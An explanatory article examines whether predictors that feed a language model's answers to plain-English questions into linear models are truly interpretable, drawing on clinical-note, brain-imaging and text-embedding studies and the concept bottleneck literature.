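# Are predictors built on a language model's answers interpretable?

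## How these predictors work and what "interpretable" can mean

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word, which enables it to answer questions about a passage. Some researchers use these answers as inputs to much simpler statistical predictors. They write a list of questions in plain English, ask the language model each question about each case, and feed the answers into a predictor such as a linear regression. *CHiLL* (McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues, 2023) did this with hospital records. *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (Benara, Singh and colleagues, 2024) used the method to predict the brain activity of people listening to stories, and *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi, 2026) used it to sort news items and rate credit risk.

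The people who build these predictors usually call them interpretable, because anyone can read the questions and see how much each answer counts. But nobody can read how the language model arrived at an answer. People still disagree about whether such a predictor is interpretable, and much of the disagreement is about what the word means.

### The two stages

The answering model is the language model, or vision-language model (one that also accepts images), that answers the questions. It takes a case x, which may be a text, an image or a record, and returns an answer to each of k fixed questions, a₁(x) to aₖ(x). Each answer becomes a question feature: an input to a predictor whose value is a language model's answer to a fixed natural-language question about the case. The final model, a small readable model that is usually linear or logistic, turns the answers into a prediction. In the logistic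 version,

p = sigmoid(w₀ + w₁a₁(x) + … + wₖaₖ(x)),

where p is the predicted probability of the outcome and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes any total into the range from 0 to 1. The developer fits the weights w to past cases with known outcomes. The answering model often needs no training for the task at all.

A toy example in *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings* (2024) uses three yes-or-no questions: is the article about AI, is it about sports, and is it about food? For the text "Apple is a technology company." the answers are yes, no and no, so the text becomes the vector [1, 0, 0]. The sentence mentions technology, not AI, so a strict reader would have answered no to the first question, but the vector doesn't show that the answer was doubtful.

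A hard answer is a plain yes or no, which enters the sum as 1 or 0, while a soft answer is a probability or score between 0 and 1. McInerney and colleagues get both from the probabilities that the language model assigns to the next word after the question. The hard answer is 1 if "yes" is the most likely word. The soft answer is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". So if "yes" has probability 0.45 and "no" has 0.15, with the rest spread over other words, the hard answer is 1 and the soft answer is 0.75. Soft answers gave them better predictions but are harder to understand, since it is not obvious what an answer of 0.75 to "Does this patient have an enlarged heart?" means.

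The questions come from people or from another language model. A radiologist wrote the ones for chest X-ray reports in *CHiLL*. Butler and colleagues have a language model draft ten questions, fit the final model, examine its mistakes and redraft. Either way, to see why the predictor gave a particular output, a person can look up the questions, the answers for that case and the weights, but not how the language model got each answer from the text. That computation involves billions of numerical parameters, which the user does not have if the model is a commercial product.

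### A worked example

Suppose an internet provider wants to use complaint letters to predict which customers will cancel. Its final model has an intercept of −1.5 and three questions. For one letter, the language model answers yes, yes and no. The second yes is wrong because the offer mentioned in the letter came from the provider's own sales desk.

| Question | Weight | Model's answer | Adds | Correct answer | Adds |
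|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the writer reported this fault before? | 1.2 | yes | 1.2 | yes | 1.2 |
| Does the writer mention an offer from a rival company? | 0.9 | yes | 0.9 | no | 0 |
| Does the writer thank a member of staff? | −0.7 | no | 0 | no | 0 |
| Total, with the intercept of −1.5 | | | 0.6 | | −0.3 |
| Predicted probability of cancelling | | | 0.65 | | 0.43 |

If the provider calls every customer who scores above one half, the mistake decides whether this customer gets a call. Yet the explanation on the clerk's screen (a repeated fault, a rival's offer, no praise for the staff) plausibly describes an unhappy customer. The weights are the same and the arithmetic is correct in both columns, so someone has to check the letter to find the error. McInerney and colleagues warn of the same problem in medicine, where an explanation can make clinical sense even though the features behind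 it are false for that patient.

Longer lists make this worse. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes a related point about COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries, so if typists get 1% of them wrong, more than half of all forms contain an error. The same calculation applies to question features. If an answering model is right 95% of the time on each question, and its errors are independent, then all the answers are right in 86% of cases with three questions, 60% with ten and 23% with 29. Many of those errors will be harmless, since a wrong answer with a weight of 0.05 hardly changes p. But when the list is long, a reader should expect any single explanation to contain at least one wrong answer.

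### What "interpretable" can mean

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) criticizes papers for calling their models interpretable without defining the word. It distinguishes three kinds of transparency, and question-based predictors fare differently under each.

Simulatability means that a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. A person can do this with a pencil for the complaint-letter model if the calculation starts from the answers, but nobody could finish in a lifetime if it starts from the letter. Even starting from the answers, the model becomes harder to simulate as the list of questions grows. Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* that people often have to examine many questions to interpret vectors of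 yes/no answers, and they propose a hierarchy that lets a reader substitute a few broad questions for many narrow ones.

Decomposability, the sense that matters most here, means that each part of the model, including each input, has its own intuitive explanation. Lipton says that this requires individually interpretable inputs, and that a linear model with heavily engineered features does not qualify. A question feature's label is an ordinary English sentence, which is easy to understand, but its value comes from a very heavily engineered language model. Lipton was writing before anyone built predictors this way, and his definition leaves open whether it applies to the label or to the process that produces the value.

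Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, one can prove that the fitting converges to a unique solution. That guarantee covers the final model's weights, but not the training of the answering model or a search in which a language model invents the questions. Lipton also cautions about the weights, because the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model includes indicators for old age or infancy. Similarly, the 0.9 weight for a rival's offer could shrink or change sign if someone added a fourth question.

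Rudin's argument is about where explanations come from. She defines a black box as a function that is either proprietary or too complicated for any human to comprehend. A common way to explain one is to build a second, simpler model that imitates it. Rudin objects that the imitation must be wrong somewhere, since a perfect imitation would make the black box unnecessary. If the imitation agrees with the black box 90% of the time, its explanation is wrong the other 10%. For high-stakes decisions, she wants inherently interpretable models, whose own computations serve as faithful explanations.

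Question-based predictors seem to fit this argument very well. They need no second model to explain them, because the sum in the table is the reason for the 0.65. Rudin also holds that such models need not lose accuracy, provided the data have a good representation in terms of naturally meaningful features. The answering model has to supply that representation, and by her definition it is a black box, often on both counts. A later survey, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021), separates fully interpretable models, whose whole calculation a person can understand, from partially interpretable ones. A question-based predictor is fully interpretable if the model is taken to start from the answers, and at most partially interpretable if it is taken to start from the text. The survey also makes a modest claim that the field tends to forget, which is that interpretability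 lets people decide whether to trust a model, and they may well decide not to.

*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) distinguishes interpretability from transparency. A lender's model can be interpretable but not transparent if the lender gives each rejected applicant a true reason for the decision but keeps the full model secret. Question-based predictors are prone to the reverse, because their owner can publish every question and weight and still be unable to explain why the language model answered yes to a particular question.

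Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, say the purpose of interpretation is to extract knowledge, and they judge it by three criteria. Predictive accuracy is how well the model fits the data. Descriptive accuracy is how well the interpretation captures what the model has learned. Relevancy is whether the result gives a particular audience insight into its problem. (Chandan Singh later helped develop the brain-imaging predictor of Benara and colleagues.) Simple models are supposed to have high descriptive accuracy almost automatically, because their coefficients can be read directly. With question features, however, the wording of the question is also an interpretation, and it can be inaccurate. "Customers who mention a rival's offer are more likely to cancel" describes the final model correctly only if a₂ responds to rivals' offers. If the answering model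 answers yes for any letter that names a price, the final model has learned something about prices, and the feature's English label is wrong.

### Concept bottleneck models

An older, related design is the concept bottleneck model, which first estimates named concepts from the input and then predicts the outcome from those concepts alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived the idea for modern neural networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. They wrote it as f(g(x)), where g turns the input into concepts and f turns the concepts into a prediction. In one of their tasks, g estimated ten clinical variables from a knee X-ray, such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space, and f graded the arthritis. In the other, g estimated 112 attributes of a photographed bird, such as wing colour, and f predicted the species.

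This design was attractive because a person could intervene. A radiologist who sees that the supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image can correct that value and see how the predicted severity changes. The word "alone" in the definition matters because if f also took the X-ray as input, its prediction could still rely on evidence that the correction didn't change. Koh and colleagues add that an intervention is valid only to the extent that the model's concepts align with the true ones. They could estimate that alignment because their training data included human labels for every concept.

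Question-based predictors drop the labels and use an off-the-shelf language model as g. This makes them cheap to build and lets anyone add a concept by typing a sentence, but there is often nothing to check the answers against. Answer accuracy is how often the answering model agrees with a trusted reference answer to the same question. Measuring it costs money, usually to hire human annotators, who answer the same questions about the same cases, typically under written instructions.

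Interventions also have a subtler problem, which depends on how f was trained. Koh and colleagues compared several ways to train the two parts. One fits f to the true concepts, while another, called sequential training, fits f to the outputs of g. Question-based predictors are normally trained sequentially, so their weights fit the language model's answers, including its errors and habits. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) describes the consequence for birds. If the score for "curved beak" actually tracks the look of the whole species, f learns to use it as evidence of species. A person who inspects the beak and corrects the score then gives f a value that no longer means what it meant in training. The worked example has the same problem. The corrected figure of 0.43 is right only if the weight of 0.9 was learned from answers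 that were mostly about rivals' offers. If those answers were about prices, the figure is still misleading after the clerk's correction.

Doubts of this sort arose early. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reports that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything semantically meaningful in the input. Researchers also worried about leakage, which is information about the outcome that a feature carries beyond what its stated meaning contains. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, have a neat example. Asked whether a bird has a gray breast, a person who sees no gray breast writes 0. A model that gives soft answers may put 0.2, because the breast is blue or the head is gray. The final model can use that 0.2 as a hint about the species, though nothing about blue breasts or gray heads appears in the question. (Formal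 measures of leakage come up with the image classifiers.)

### The claim and the objection

The case for these predictors is that the list of questions is the whole model. Benara and colleagues call their 29 questions "a human-readable description of the entire model", and Butler and colleagues write of "end-to-end transparency". The final model adds up its inputs, so there are no hidden interactions between them. A doctor, a loan officer or a rejected applicant can check each answer against the case, dispute it and change it, and anyone can then redo the sum. A reader can check in a minute whether a letter mentions a rival, but can't check a direct forecast that the customer will leave until the customer has left or stayed.

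Readable models deserve some of this credit. Murdoch and colleagues describe researchers who inspected a model of deaths from pneumonia and found that it treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. Asthmatic patients had died less often because they received more aggressive care, so a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have given them low priority. Nobody would have spotted this in a neural network's internal numbers, but the discovery also depended on the asthma column recording which patients actually had asthma.

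The objection is that the opaque reasoning has moved into the answers, where it is harder to notice because each answer has a clear English label. McInerney and colleagues acknowledge that the inference of the features "remains opaque". Their example is a predictor of death in hospital that includes the question "Is the patient at risk of death?" The answer will predict well but explain nothing, because the reader still has to find out what in the record produced it. In the extreme case, the list has a single question, which is the outcome itself. Such a predictor has one weight and is easy to simulate, but all the reasoning happens out of sight. At the other extreme, questions such as whether a note contains the word "asthma" require almost no reasoning. Most real lists fall somewhere between, and the weights look equally simple wherever they fall.

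Proponents concede much of this. Benara and colleagues write that inaccurate answers make the explanation less faithful. Butler and colleagues write that a miscalibrated answering model can corrupt otherwise transparent logic, so developers must validate the answers separately from the predictions. A defender can also reply that the nurse or clerk who used to fill in the form was opaque too, a point that belongs with the comparison of human annotators and language models. So the two sides disagree less about whether the answering stage is opaque than about how much damage the opacity does, which varies from case to case. Three questions help to assess that damage.

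The simplest test is whether the answers are accurate. Checking this requires expert labels, labels from careful annotators, or recorded facts. A high average accuracy is only partly reassuring, because the answering model may still get one question wrong most of the time, and that question may carry the largest weight in the predictor.

The language model's answers can leak information that the questions don't cover, and a predictor can owe its success to this leakage. One warning sign is that the predictor does better than true answers to the same questions would allow. Soft answers can leak more than hard ones, but even a hard yes can leak if the answering model has predicted the outcome and given the answer that fits.

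An answer is faithful to the question if it depends on what the question asks and not on something else correlated with it. (Rudin uses "faithful" differently, to mean that an explanation matches a model's computation.) Accurate answers can be unfaithful. An answering model that recognises a species and recalls what its beak usually looks like will be right about most beaks without using the beak in the picture, but it will be wrong about a bird with an unusual beak, which is the case somebody wanted to check. The direct test is to change the question. The answers should stay nearly the same if the question is paraphrased, and they should change if it asks about something else. If the predictor works just as well with the questions scrambled, a person learns very little from reading them.

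## Predicting brain activity from the answers to 29 questions

Activity across people's brains rises and falls as they listen to a story, and neuroscientists want to know what in the story drives these changes. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks the activity through changes in blood oxygen in each voxel, a small block of brain tissue. An encoding model predicts each voxel's response from features of the text. These features are usually an embedding, a long list of numbers from inside a language model that represents a piece of text. Embeddings predict the responses well, but their individual numbers aren't labeled with meanings, so a scientist can predict a voxel's response and still not know what in the text it responds to.

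Benara and colleagues replaced the embedding with answers to yes/no questions and called the method QA-Emb. This is probably the best case for a readable list of questions, because the purpose is to understand the brain, and neuroscientists already know enough about it to check some of the results.

### From stories to voxels

Three people each listened to more than 20 hours of podcast stories in a scanner. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote 674 questions in response to six prompts. Some prompts asked for general properties of sentences in a story, one asked GPT-4 to draw on the neuroscience literature, and another showed it sentences from the stories.

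Two much smaller open models, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3 8B, then answered every question about the ten words leading up to each moment of the story. These snippets can start or end mid-sentence. One example in the prompt is "i felt like a fly on the wall just waiting for", with "yes" as the correct answer to whether it uses figurative language. The stories contain about 154,000 snippets, so asking every question about each one takes about 104 million answers, far more than human annotators could supply. The researchers averaged the answers across models and prompts, so a feature can fall between 0 and 1 when the answers differ. They also added delayed copies of each feature because the fMRI signal lags behind the words.

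Each brain has about 100,000 voxels. Benara and colleagues compressed them into 100 components, which are patterns of activity across many voxels, predicted the components, and converted the predictions back into voxels. For each component, ridge regression picks the weights θ that minimize

Σᵢ (yᵢ − θ·v(xᵢ))² + λ‖θ‖²,

where yᵢ is the measured response at time i, v(xᵢ) is the vector of answers and λ sets the penalty on large weights. To shorten the list, the researchers used elastic net, which also penalizes the absolute size of the weights. The extra penalty pushes the weights of redundant questions to exactly zero. They then refitted the ridge regression with the questions that were left.

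### How well the questions predict

The researchers tested the model on two stories that they had not used to fit it. The correlation between predicted and measured responses, averaged over voxels and people, was 0.116. This was 26% higher than the correlation for the main baseline, Eng1000, an older interpretable model that describes words by how often they occur near each of 985 other words. QA-Emb also did 5% better than the embedding from BERT, an early language model, but 7% worse than the best embedding from the LLaMA family of models. The 26% gain implies a correlation of 0.092 for Eng1000, but the paper elsewhere reports 0.097, which would make the gain only about 20%.

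A correlation of 0.116 is small, explaining just over 1% of the variation. But fMRI is noisy, and the average covers the whole cortex, including many voxels that have little to do with language. Even the best LLaMA embedding reached only about 0.125.

The answers to 29 questions predicted brain activity better than all 985 features of Eng1000, with a correlation of 0.122 compared with 0.118. Both figures come from one person, S03, whose brain activity was the easiest of the three to predict. Using all 674 questions gave about 0.14 for S03, so shortening the list reduced accuracy somewhat. In the slides for their conference talk, Benara and colleagues say that 35 questions were needed. Much of the same group later published results for all three people in *Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience* (Singh, Antonello and colleagues, 2025). They selected 35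 of 606 questions and reached an average correlation of 0.097, 13.9% higher than Eng1000's.

### Reading the list

The 29 questions take a couple of minutes to read. The one with the largest average weight asks whether the sentence expresses skepticism or disbelief, and the next two ask about dialogue and about relationships between people. The weights fall off slowly, with the last question still having more than half the weight of the first, so no small group of questions holds most of the weight. Three questions ask about dialogue and three about sensations. The last two questions on the list are effectively the same, since one asks whether the sentence "mentions" a specific location or place and the other whether it "references" one.

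That pair shows how a ranking can mislead. Ridge regression splits the weight equally between two identical features. These two questions have weights of 0.547 and 0.545 relative to the top question, as one would expect if the answering models gave them nearly the same answers. The near-equal weights are mildly reassuring, because a paraphrase shouldn't change the answer. But a reader who trusts the ranking will conclude that places matter least, when the two questions together may well outweigh any other.

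The questions are also only part of the model. Each one has its own weight in every voxel, so 29 questions come with about 2.9 million weights per person, even before counting the delayed copies. The researchers draw these weights as maps of the cortex, one for each question, rather than reading them as numbers. On their project page, Microsoft's *automated brain explanations*, they describe the later model as "just 35 questions and a map showing their linear weights". Most of the science is in the maps, and the value of each map depends on the quality of its question.

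### Maps as outside evidence

One of the 29 questions is whether the sentence describes a physical environment or setting. Its weights picked out the occipital place area and the retrosplenial complex, two regions that earlier researchers had linked to places and navigation. The map of weights for "Is the sentence grammatically complex?" closely resembled the language network, which researchers normally locate by comparing responses to sentences with responses to nonwords. The maps were similar in the two people whose brain activity the model predicted best.

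This is better evidence about the answers than a high correlation would be. The answering models were given no brain data, and the researchers who discovered the place areas never used these questions. If the answers about settings had been arbitrary, we would not expect their weights to fall on regions that other experiments had tied to places. So the answers must contain information about settings, or about something that accompanies settings in stories. A passage that sets a scene usually also has visual detail, concrete nouns and people moving about, and a feature that tracked any of these might produce much the same map. The grammar map is weaker evidence, because the language network responds to sentences in general.

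Other maps have little basis in earlier research. For example, the weights for "Does the sentence describe a physical action?" lean strongly to the right side of the brain. Benara and colleagues suggest that such maps may offer new insights. That may be true, but an answering model that misread the question could also produce a surprising map. Comparison with known anatomy can only validate questions whose maps neuroscientists could already have drawn.

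Singh and colleagues did much more checking. They use each question to test a hypothesis. For example, "Does the input mention time?" tests whether some brain areas selectively respond to language about time. They compared their 35 maps with Neurosynth, an automated summary of published fMRI studies, and found a plausible keyword for 27. The correlation was positive for 26 of the 27 and averaged 0.17. Many of the matches were rough, which would lower the average. The Neurosynth keyword for time, for example, may refer to tasks that involve timing.

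They also put one of the original participants, S02, back in the scanner to hear two hours of artificial stories, in which each paragraph emphasized the subject of one question. For some questions, they reused scans of S02 from an earlier study of this kind. If the map for the location question is right, paragraphs about locations should activate the regions with high weights. Across the whole cortex, the responses correlated positively with the maps for 33 of the 35 questions, with an average correlation of 0.16. In the best-predicted 1% of voxels, the average rose to 0.43, although only eight questions were individually significant there. This is the most convincing test of the labels so far, because anyone can read a paragraph and see whether it is about a location. A language model wrote the paragraphs, but a person can check two hours of stories far more easily than millions of answers.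 For this one participant, the evidence is good for a few questions and encouraging for most of the others.

Singh and colleagues also asked experts to rate how important each question would be for predicting brain responses. Only 12 replied, and their ranking correlated weakly with the real one (0.31, p = 0.071). Questions about technical terminology and cultural references predicted much better than the experts expected. Singh and colleagues suggest this is because these ideas are abstract and don't correspond to well-known theories. The answers may instead track something simpler, such as rare words. If so, the experts may have judged the questions correctly and missed only that the answers track this other feature.

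### Why prediction does not settle what a feature means

Neuroscientists have faced this ambiguity before, with embeddings. Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, argue that language models fit brain data because they capture a wide variety of linguistic phenomena. That would happen whether or not brains also try to predict the next word, which is a popular explanation for the resemblance. Language models trained only on text even predict the auditory cortex's response to speech. *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, in The Transmitter, describes how researchers had to develop a way to disturb the inside of such a model to find out why. In Jia (2026), *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, all the language-model features failed the tests of alignment with the brain, and control variables accounted for the apparent successes.

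*A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) describes the general problem that a successful prediction proves the features contain the relevant information, but doesn't show which components carry it. Question features are supposed to solve this by naming every component, which works if the names are accurate.

Even if the features' names were perfectly accurate, the weights would still depend on which features were chosen, a difficulty that a reviewer of the 35-question study raises in *Open reviews* (2026). Suppose that a voxel's predicted response is 3a₁ + a₂, where a₁ is the answer about places and a₂ the answer about movement. If we replace the two features with their sum, s = a₁ + a₂, and their difference, d = a₁ − a₂, the same prediction becomes 2s + d. The voxel and the accuracy are unchanged, but the weights are different, and a reader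 would interpret them differently. The questions are convenient features because people can understand them, but that isn't evidence that the brain divides up language the same way. The reviewer points out that visual areas have positive weights for questions about texture and introspection, although the participants were only listening, and asks what that could mean.

The reviewer also doubts one of Singh and colleagues' stronger claims, that their 35 questions beat LLaMA embeddings by 12% on average. LLaMA clearly predicted better for S03, and the researchers let it see only ten words at a time, a handicap for a model that can use much more context. The reviewer suggests cutting the LLaMA embedding down to 35 features as well. If the smaller embedding did as well as the questions on small amounts of data, the questions' advantage there would come from having few features, not from being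 readable. The questions did worse with electrodes placed directly on the brain, where they needed added sound features to roughly match an embedding from GPT-2 XL, an older language model. The reviewer would accept that the questions predict about as well as LLaMA and are easier to interpret, which is enough to support the case for readable lists.

### Wrong answers and good predictions

Benara and colleagues checked answer accuracy separately, on 54 collections of labelled texts, each with its own yes/no question. The answering models did fairly well on average. They did worst on "Is the input about math research?", where their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. They answered yes to most of the texts that were not about math research. Those texts came from other quantitative fields, such as chemistry, and were full of numbers, notation and statistics.

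In effect, the models were judging roughly whether the text looks mathematical instead of answering the question they were asked. If the other texts had been film reviews, the same models would probably have scored almost perfectly, and nobody would have noticed the problem. So high accuracy can depend on which negative examples the test includes.

The researchers argue that the questions about stories are easier, because a snippet has ten words while these texts average more than 50. This is plausible for "Does the sentence include numerical information?" but less so for grammatical complexity, which is hard to judge when a snippet breaks off in the middle of a clause. The check also used different texts and mostly different questions, so it doesn't measure the accuracy of any of the 29 features. Human annotators could measure it quite cheaply, since a sample of 200 snippets for each question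 would take 5,800 answers.

To save money, Benara and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small older language model, to reproduce LLaMA-3 8B's answers to all 674 questions at once, a technique called distillation. On the test stories, RoBERTa matched only 88.5% of LLaMA's answers, so about 78 answers differed on a typical snippet, but the brain predictions hardly changed.

| Person | Original answers | Copy, hard answers | Copy, soft answers | Eng1000 |
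|---|---|---|---|---|
| S01 | 0.081 | 0.083 | 0.080 | 0.077 |
| S02 | 0.124 | 0.118 | 0.118 | 0.096 |
| S03 | 0.136 | 0.132 | 0.142 | 0.117 |
| Average | 0.114 | 0.111 | 0.113 | 0.097 |

Benara and colleagues explain that each prediction draws on many questions and many snippets, which reduces the effect of any single error. This holds if the errors are random. If the copy flips each answer with probability e, a true answer a becomes e + (1 − 2e)a on average. With e = 0.115, the gap between yes and no shrinks to 77% of its original size, and the regression can compensate with a larger weight. Averaging over more snippets reduces the remaining noise.

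Adding more snippets doesn't remove systematic errors. If a language model always misclassifies chemistry as mathematics, the regression will learn a good weight for a feature with the wrong name.

The table also supports a less comfortable reading, which is that brain prediction is a poor test of whether individual answers are right. More than a tenth of the answers changed and the average score fell by 0.003 at most. For S01 the hard answers from the copy predicted slightly better than the originals, and for S03 the soft ones did. Someone who saw only these scores could not work out which answers were the originals. (The 88.5% may itself flatter the copy. If the right answer to a question is no for 90% of snippets, a model that always answers no will match 90% of the time.)

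The two readings are compatible, and which one matters depends on what the reader wants to know. A map of the cortex pools 27,449 moments, so random errors have little effect, and comparisons with known anatomy may expose some of the systematic ones. But a reader who wants to know why the model predicted a burst of activity at one moment must rely on that moment's 29 answers. At the copy's error rate, about three of them would differ from the original model's answers, which may themselves have been wrong. Hospitals and lenders mostly need explanations of individual predictions. A harder test of the questions would be to replace them with unrelated text and see whether the predictions get worse, as researchers have done with questions put to a language model about its own answers.

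### How long a list people can read

A longer list of questions improved the brain predictor very little. The average correlation was 0.111 with 376 questions and 0.116 with 674. General-purpose embeddings need far more questions because they have to compare texts on any subject. CQG-MBQA, the system in *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings*, uses thousands. Its developers sort a large collection of texts into clusters and ask a language model for questions that get a yes for one cluster and a no for its neighbours. For example, "Does it live in water?" is too broad to separate whales and dolphins from sharks, giraffes and eagles, and a question about echolocation works better.

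These sharper questions improved the results. On a standard test of whether two sentences have similar meanings, CQG-MBQA scored 77.6, compared with 65.2 for questions written in the style of QA-Emb and 85.9 for the best opaque embedding. Its score levelled off at around 3,000 questions.

The developers measure how hard an embedding is to read by its "cognitive load". For two texts with answer vectors u and v, this is u·v, the number of questions to which both texts get a yes. A reader who wants to know why the system considers two texts similar would have to go through all of these questions. The average was 449 for CQG-MBQA and 1,467 for the QA-Emb style of question, so the newer system is about three times easier to read by this measure. But at ten seconds per question, 449 questions would still take an hour and a quarter for one pair of sentences.

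A long list of questions can also make it too expensive to get every answer from a language model. The developers estimate that using GPT-4o-mini, a cheap commercial model, to answer 10,000 questions about 8.8 million web articles would cost about $245,000. They therefore trained a substitute that does the job for $41 and matches 96% of the language model's answers. It converts each text into an ordinary embedding, the kind of list of unnamed numbers that the questions were meant to replace, and a small classifier for each question predicts the answer from that embedding.

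In one of the developers' own examples, a study found that cocoa improved cognitive function and blood pressure in elderly people. The system answered yes when asked whether the research aims to understand or treat neurological conditions, although the study's title mentions no such condition. The developers present this as a subtle distinction that the system captured, but a strict annotator might well have answered no.

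Oda and colleagues' question hierarchy has four levels, from 213 general questions to 13,914 specific ones. The system computes its answers at a detailed level but shows the reader the broader questions one level up. This left less to read without reducing performance, because the system still uses the detailed answers.

The substitution is only safe if a yes to the specific question implies a yes to the general one. The researchers tested this with another language model. Between many of the levels, it classified the implication as holding for more than 67% of questions, so many others may not follow. In their example, "Is the information provided related to health or medical conditions?" becomes "Does the article discuss physical or anatomical concepts?", but an article about health insurance or grief could get a yes to the first question and a no to the second.

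The system also performed best when it recorded a yes for any probability above 0.3. For many of those yes answers, the model had assigned a higher probability to no. Oda and colleagues acknowledge that people may disagree with the recorded answers more often when the threshold is low. They also write that the list is too long to inspect by hand, so they examined only a sample of the questions.

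## Predicting patient outcomes from questions about clinical notes

Many hospitals estimate a patient's risk with small, readable scores that doctors can often add up at the bedside. The scores rely mostly on measurements and diagnoses, because anything else requires someone to read the notes. A language model can read the notes cheaply, and a linear model built on its answers closely resembles the scores that doctors already trust. But a doctor uses a score on one patient at a time, so wrong answers don't average out as they do over thousands of moments of brain activity.

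McInerney and colleagues built CHiLL with this use in mind, and they stated the main objections to it themselves.

### Questions from diagnosis codes and from a radiologist

CHiLL used Flan-T5-XXL to answer the questions. This open model runs on a single graphics card, so a hospital can use it without sending patient data to an outside company. The researchers split long notes into as many as four chunks, asked each question about each chunk and kept the highest value. A mistaken yes for one chunk therefore makes the answer for the whole note a yes.

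For patients in intensive care, the researchers predicted readmission within 30 days and death in hospital, among other outcomes. They used ten questions about whether the patient had each of the ten most common diagnosis codes, and two broader ones about chronic illness and life-threatening conditions. For chest X-rays, a radiologist on the team wrote 105 questions about the written reports, and the final model used the answers to predict 12 labels, such as pneumonia and edema (fluid in the lungs). These predictions had no practical use because an automatic program had already extracted the labels from the same reports, but the experiment showed how an expert could design the features.

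The table gives each version's AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome gets a higher score than one who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Inputs | Readmission | Death in hospital | X-ray labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual diagnosis codes | 0.645 | 0.697 | – |
| Ten code questions, hard answers | 0.589 | 0.699 | – |
| Ten code questions, soft answers | 0.614 | 0.752 | – |
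| All questions, hard answers | 0.603 | 0.719 | 0.828 |
| All questions, soft answers | 0.626 | 0.806 | 0.889 |
| Weighted counts of 30,000 words | 0.694 | 0.872 | 0.952 |
| Flan-T5's direct forecast, no final model | 0.579 | 0.816 | 0.800 |

Replacing soft answers with hard ones, which are easier to check, lowered AUC by about 0.02 for readmission, 0.09 for deaths and 0.06 for the X-ray labels. Both kinds of answers predicted worse than simple word counts, which are hard to interpret because the weight is spread over thousands of words.

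Soft answers about the ten codes predicted deaths better than true answers would allow, which is one warning sign of leakage. They gave an AUC of 0.752, compared with 0.697 for the codes themselves, and the advantage vanished with hard answers. The soft answers may also have reflected how ill the patient sounded (researchers have studied this kind of leakage more closely in image classifiers). But the difference could also come from flaws in the codes, since hospitals assign them mainly for billing and often leave things out. The confidence intervals also overlap, and the soft answers were worse than the codes at predicting readmission.

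Unreliable codes are also a poor standard for checking the model's answers, so the X-ray reports provide a better check. The radiologist labelled 50 of them by hand, and Flan-T5's soft answers scored much higher against these labels than its answers about diagnoses did against the codes. The researchers published the scores as a distribution, so readers can't look up how accurate the answers to a particular question were. They also had to exclude questions from the AUC comparison if they asked about a finding that none of the 50 reports contained.

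The radiologist also marked which questions should count towards each label, and the researchers checked whether these questions had the largest weights. On average, a relevant question outranked an irrelevant one 67% of the time (a mean AUC of 0.67). The top-ranked question was relevant for five of the 12 labels, a precision of 0.42. Based on the radiologist's grouping, a random pick would have been relevant less than a tenth of the time. Agreement varied widely between labels. The AUC was a perfect 1.00 for an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the heart and the structures around it), which had only one relevant question, but 0.29 for lung opacity, which is worse than chance.

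Sensible weights are only weak evidence that the answers are accurate. If Flan-T5 answered yes to "Does this patient have Kerley B lines?" (thin lines that fluid can produce on an X-ray) whenever a report mentioned edema, the question would get a large positive weight for edema, as a radiologist would expect. But the answers would not reliably show whether patients had Kerley B lines.

### Following up odd results

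The best evidence for CHiLL's readability comes from a few cases in which the researchers noticed something strange and looked into it.

In the readmission model, coronary atherosclerosis (narrowed heart arteries) had one of the largest positive weights, which made little clinical sense. It was no longer among the top features when the researchers fitted the model to the actual codes instead, so they suspect that Flan-T5 had answered the question badly. They needed the codes to support this suspicion, but a hospital that had reliable codes for every question wouldn't need Flan-T5 to answer them. A badly answered question with a plausible weight probably wouldn't have raised suspicion.

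Another odd weight concerned apical lucency, a dark area at the top of the lung that suggests a pneumothorax (air trapped outside the lung). A pneumothorax can cause atelectasis, the collapse of lung tissue, so apical lucency should count in favour of atelectasis, but its weight counted against it. McInerney and colleagues suspect that radiologists who find a pneumothorax, which is an emergency, often don't spend time looking for the less important atelectasis or writing it down. If so, the weight correctly reflects what radiologists report, but a student who took it for medical knowledge would learn something false.

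In the third case, the model appeared to be wrong because it predicted edema for a report that the automatic program had labelled negative. The largest contributions to the prediction came from "alveolar filling process" and "alveolar fluid". The radiologist confirmed that both described the report accurately, though they more often indicate pneumonia. After rereading the report, the radiologist concluded that the prediction was correct and the reference label was wrong.

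Reference labels are sometimes wrong. *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* compares a language model's answers with routine data from radiation oncology. The answers matched the routine data 83.8% of the time on the test set, but a manual review found that about 7.5% of the routine data was inaccurate. Some of the answers counted as errors may therefore have been correct.

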